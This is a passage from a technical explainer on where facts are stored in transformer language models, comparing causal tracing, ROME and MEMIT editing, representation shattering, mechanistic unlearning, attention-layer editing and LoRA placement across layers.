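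A trace also describes only one run, and its peak can shift with the wording of the prompt, whereas an edit applies to every input. Whether an edit works may therefore depend mostly on properties of the layer that are the same for all facts, such as how clearly it represents subjects and how many attention layers come after it. That would explain why the choice of layer predicts an edit's success well even though the trace of the individual fact predicts little.

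### Five meanings of "where knowledge lives"

Much of the dispute comes from treating several questions as one. The table lists five possible meanings of "the place where a fact lives", with a test for each and the answer for "Seattle" in the unedited two-layer network.

| Meaning | Test | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| The weights without which the fact is lost | Remove them, then try to recover the fact by other prompts, probes or retraining | Layer 2 |
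| The weights that are enough to produce it | Copy them into a network that lacks the fact but is otherwise the same | Layer 2 |
| The activations that carry it | Restore them in a corrupted run, as in causal tracing | Layer 2's output |
| The place where it can be changed | Edit there, then test rewordings and similar subjects | Layer 1 or layer 2 |
| The whole network | Compare changes to the chosen part with equally large changes elsewhere and with changes throughout | No, since removing layer 1 loses nothing |

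The first two answers differ if both layers add 4 for "Seattle". The layers then form an OR arrangement, in which either one is enough to produce "Seattle", so someone who wants to remove the fact has to change both.

Editing experiments can therefore support the fourth kind of claim without supporting the first. Hase and colleagues apply this point to the many studies that locate a behaviour and then edit the same place to confirm the location. If the edit would have worked just as well elsewhere, its success is not evidence for the location. They still credit causal tracing with showing that the last subject token matters, since ROME works better there than at other tokens.

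The fifth meaning is worth taking seriously because facts share weights. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three separate circles. Each fact gives the entity that is one to four places away from another, clockwise or anticlockwise. After training, the model's internal representations of the entities also formed rings.

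Using ROME to correct a fact that the model had got wrong lowered its accuracy on other facts by about 22 percentage points on average. Inserting false facts did more harm the further they moved an entity. An edit that put the neighbour one place away from its true position lowered accuracy on facts about an unrelated circle by about 2 points, while moving it two places lowered accuracy by about 67. The edits also distorted the rings, and the amount of distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy across edits. In Llama 3 8B, false edits to the order of the months distorted the ring of months and lowered scores on a reasoning benchmark, and larger changes did more damage.

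Part of this damage follows from the update formula, which applies some of the change to every key with s above zero. But a two-layer model that stores tens of thousands of facts in few weights has much less room to keep its keys apart than GPT-2 XL, where a ROME edit lowered the score for similar subjects by less than 3 points. The toy result shows that a local change to the weights can have widespread effects, so it is misleading to call the edited matrix the place where one fact is stored. It doesn't show how large such effects are for a single edit to a large model.

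### Removing a fact

Someone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model needs the first meaning, and localisation could still be useful here. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to choose which components to retrain. "Output tracing", which includes causal tracing, selects components by their effect on the final answer. The other way is to work out the stages of recall first, then select the MLPs that look up the fact and add it to the subject's representation.

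Output tracing may favour the components that extract an answer and put it in the right format. Retraining those components could stop the model from giving a fact in answer to one kind of question, but leave the fact in the model's representation of the subject, where the model could still use it to answer another kind.

They tested Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on CounterFact and on a set of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. To find the lookup layers for athletes, they trained probes to read the sport from each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact's answers are too varied for such probes, so they used path patching there, first finding the components that affect the answer directly and then the MLPs that affect it through those components.

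With each choice of components, they fine-tuned only the selected weights to give a wrong answer, such as the wrong sport for an athlete. The training also rewarded the model for keeping other facts and for predicting ordinary text. The selections contained equal numbers of parameters, and the comparisons included randomly chosen components, all MLPs and the whole model. They then tried to get the old fact back in three ways:

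- They asked for it in a multiple-choice question instead of a sentence to complete.
- They retrained the model on the true answers for half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half.
- They trained probes to read the old answer from the activations.

Guo and colleagues report that edits to the lookup layers withstood all three better than edits chosen by output tracing, and had fewer side effects. Edits chosen by output tracing often did no better than retraining the whole model, and sometimes did worse, which agrees with the doubts Hase and colleagues raised about tracing.

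In the two-layer network, an edit to layer 1 passes an ordinary test because the model answers "Paris", but layer 2 still adds 4 for "Seattle". A new question format that bypasses layer 1's contribution would bring back the old answer. The two papers don't conflict, because where an edit is made may matter little for changing an answer but much more for removing the mechanism that produces the old one.

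The retraining test is more convincing for some edits than for others. In one task, the edit gave each athlete in a mixed group a wrong sport. Retraining the model on the true sports of half the athletes gives it little information about the rest, so if it recovers those too, the knowledge must have survived the edit. In another task, the edit relabeled all the athletes from one sport, such as basketball, as golfers. A model retrained on half of them could learn the rule that those it calls golfers play basketball, and recover the rest without having kept any knowledge of individuals.

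Choosing lookup layers also takes more work than running a trace, because the researchers have to understand the mechanism first. For facts about athletes, they relied on probes to choose the layers, and probes show only correlation. Knowing where remnants of a fact are stored is not always enough to remove them. Guo and colleagues cite Hong and colleagues, who targeted the MLPs that held the remaining knowledge but found no practical method that fully erased it.

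### Does attention store facts too?

Editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT change only MLPs. In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that this leaves old knowledge in attention layers. They ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts in Qwen2.5-7B and found the familiar MLP effect in the middle layers, but also a strong attention effect in roughly the first five layers, at the middle and last tokens of the subject.

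IntAttn-Edit treats an attention layer's output matrix as a second key-value store. The key is the mixture of value vectors that the heads have gathered, and the matrix turns it into the layer's output. The method computes separate updates for the attention and MLP layers and scales each by its share of the total tracing effect. Attention's share is 30% in Qwen and 10% in Mistral-7B.

IntAttn-Edit's gains over MEMIT are mostly small. After 500 simultaneous edits on a question-answering dataset, Qwen gave the new answer in 92.1% of cases with IntAttn-Edit and 91.1% with MEMIT. For Mistral, the figures were 86.2% and 83.6%. The largest difference among these large batches was for Mistral on a dataset of false facts, where IntAttn-Edit scored 77.8% and MEMIT 72.2%. In some settings, IntAttn-Edit also scored lower than a method that changes only MLPs. With 300 edits to Qwen on the question-answering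 dataset, it scored 94.0%, while the MLP-only method AlphaEdit scored 95.0%.

Neither part of Liu and colleagues' evidence establishes their conclusion that attention stores facts. The early attention effect in the traces could again come from assembling the subject's name. The better edits show that changing attention weights is useful, which could be true even if those weights held no facts before the edit. The method also shrinks the MLP update and spreads the edit over more layers, and either change might help by itself. An equally large update spread over additional MLP layers would be a useful comparison.

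To test whether attention weights store a fact, researchers would have to remove the mapping from those weights and check that the model loses the fact but still recognises the subject. The best evidence that attention holds facts is still what Geva and colleagues read from the weights of some heads, but they did not run this test.

### Where new learning settles

Fine-tuning gives yet another answer about where to change a model. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B five kinds of material with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. They trained these matrices in all 32 layers or only in an early, middle or late quarter of the network. They measured whether the model learned the material (acquisition), applied it in new cases (transfer) and avoided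 using it where it didn't apply (boundedness).

| Material | Best quarter | Acquisition, against all layers | Transfer, against all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new word for a known concept | Early | 97% against 100% | 41% against 85% |
| A new fact | Late | 52% against 90% | 63% against 82% |
| A rule about when to respond in a certain way | Late for the response, middle for when to withhold it | 93% (late) against 94% | 90% (middle) against 94% |
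| An invented causal rule | Middle | 99% against 100% | 68% against 80% |
| A procedure with ordered steps | Middle | 76% against 83% | 62% against 69% |

For facts, training the early quarter of the layers worked worst, with 32% acquisition and 20% transfer. Late layers also beat early ones on transfer of facts in all four of the other models tested. Training all layers gave much better acquisition and transfer than training any single quarter, although training only the late layers was 24 points better at withholding the fact where it didn't apply. Training all layers also uses four times as many parameters, but the main patterns largely persisted when the researchers matched the parameter counts.

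The best place to install a fact depends on the method, so this result doesn't contradict the research on recall, which points to MLPs in early and middle layers, or the success of ROME at layer 6 of 28. ROME computes a value for a subject the model already knows and inserts it at exactly the right key. LoRA has to find a solution by gradient descent from a handful of examples, and late layers are close to the output, where a small change can directly make the right word more likely. The dependence on method is another reason not to assume that the best place to install a fact is where the model keeps the facts it learned in its original training.

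Ramnauth and Scassellati also caution against reading their results as a map of separate modules. Across the five models, the kind of material explained 25% of the variation, and the choice of model explained 34%. They used Llama to choose the amount of training for each kind of material, then reused those amounts for the other models, which may account for some of the difference between models.
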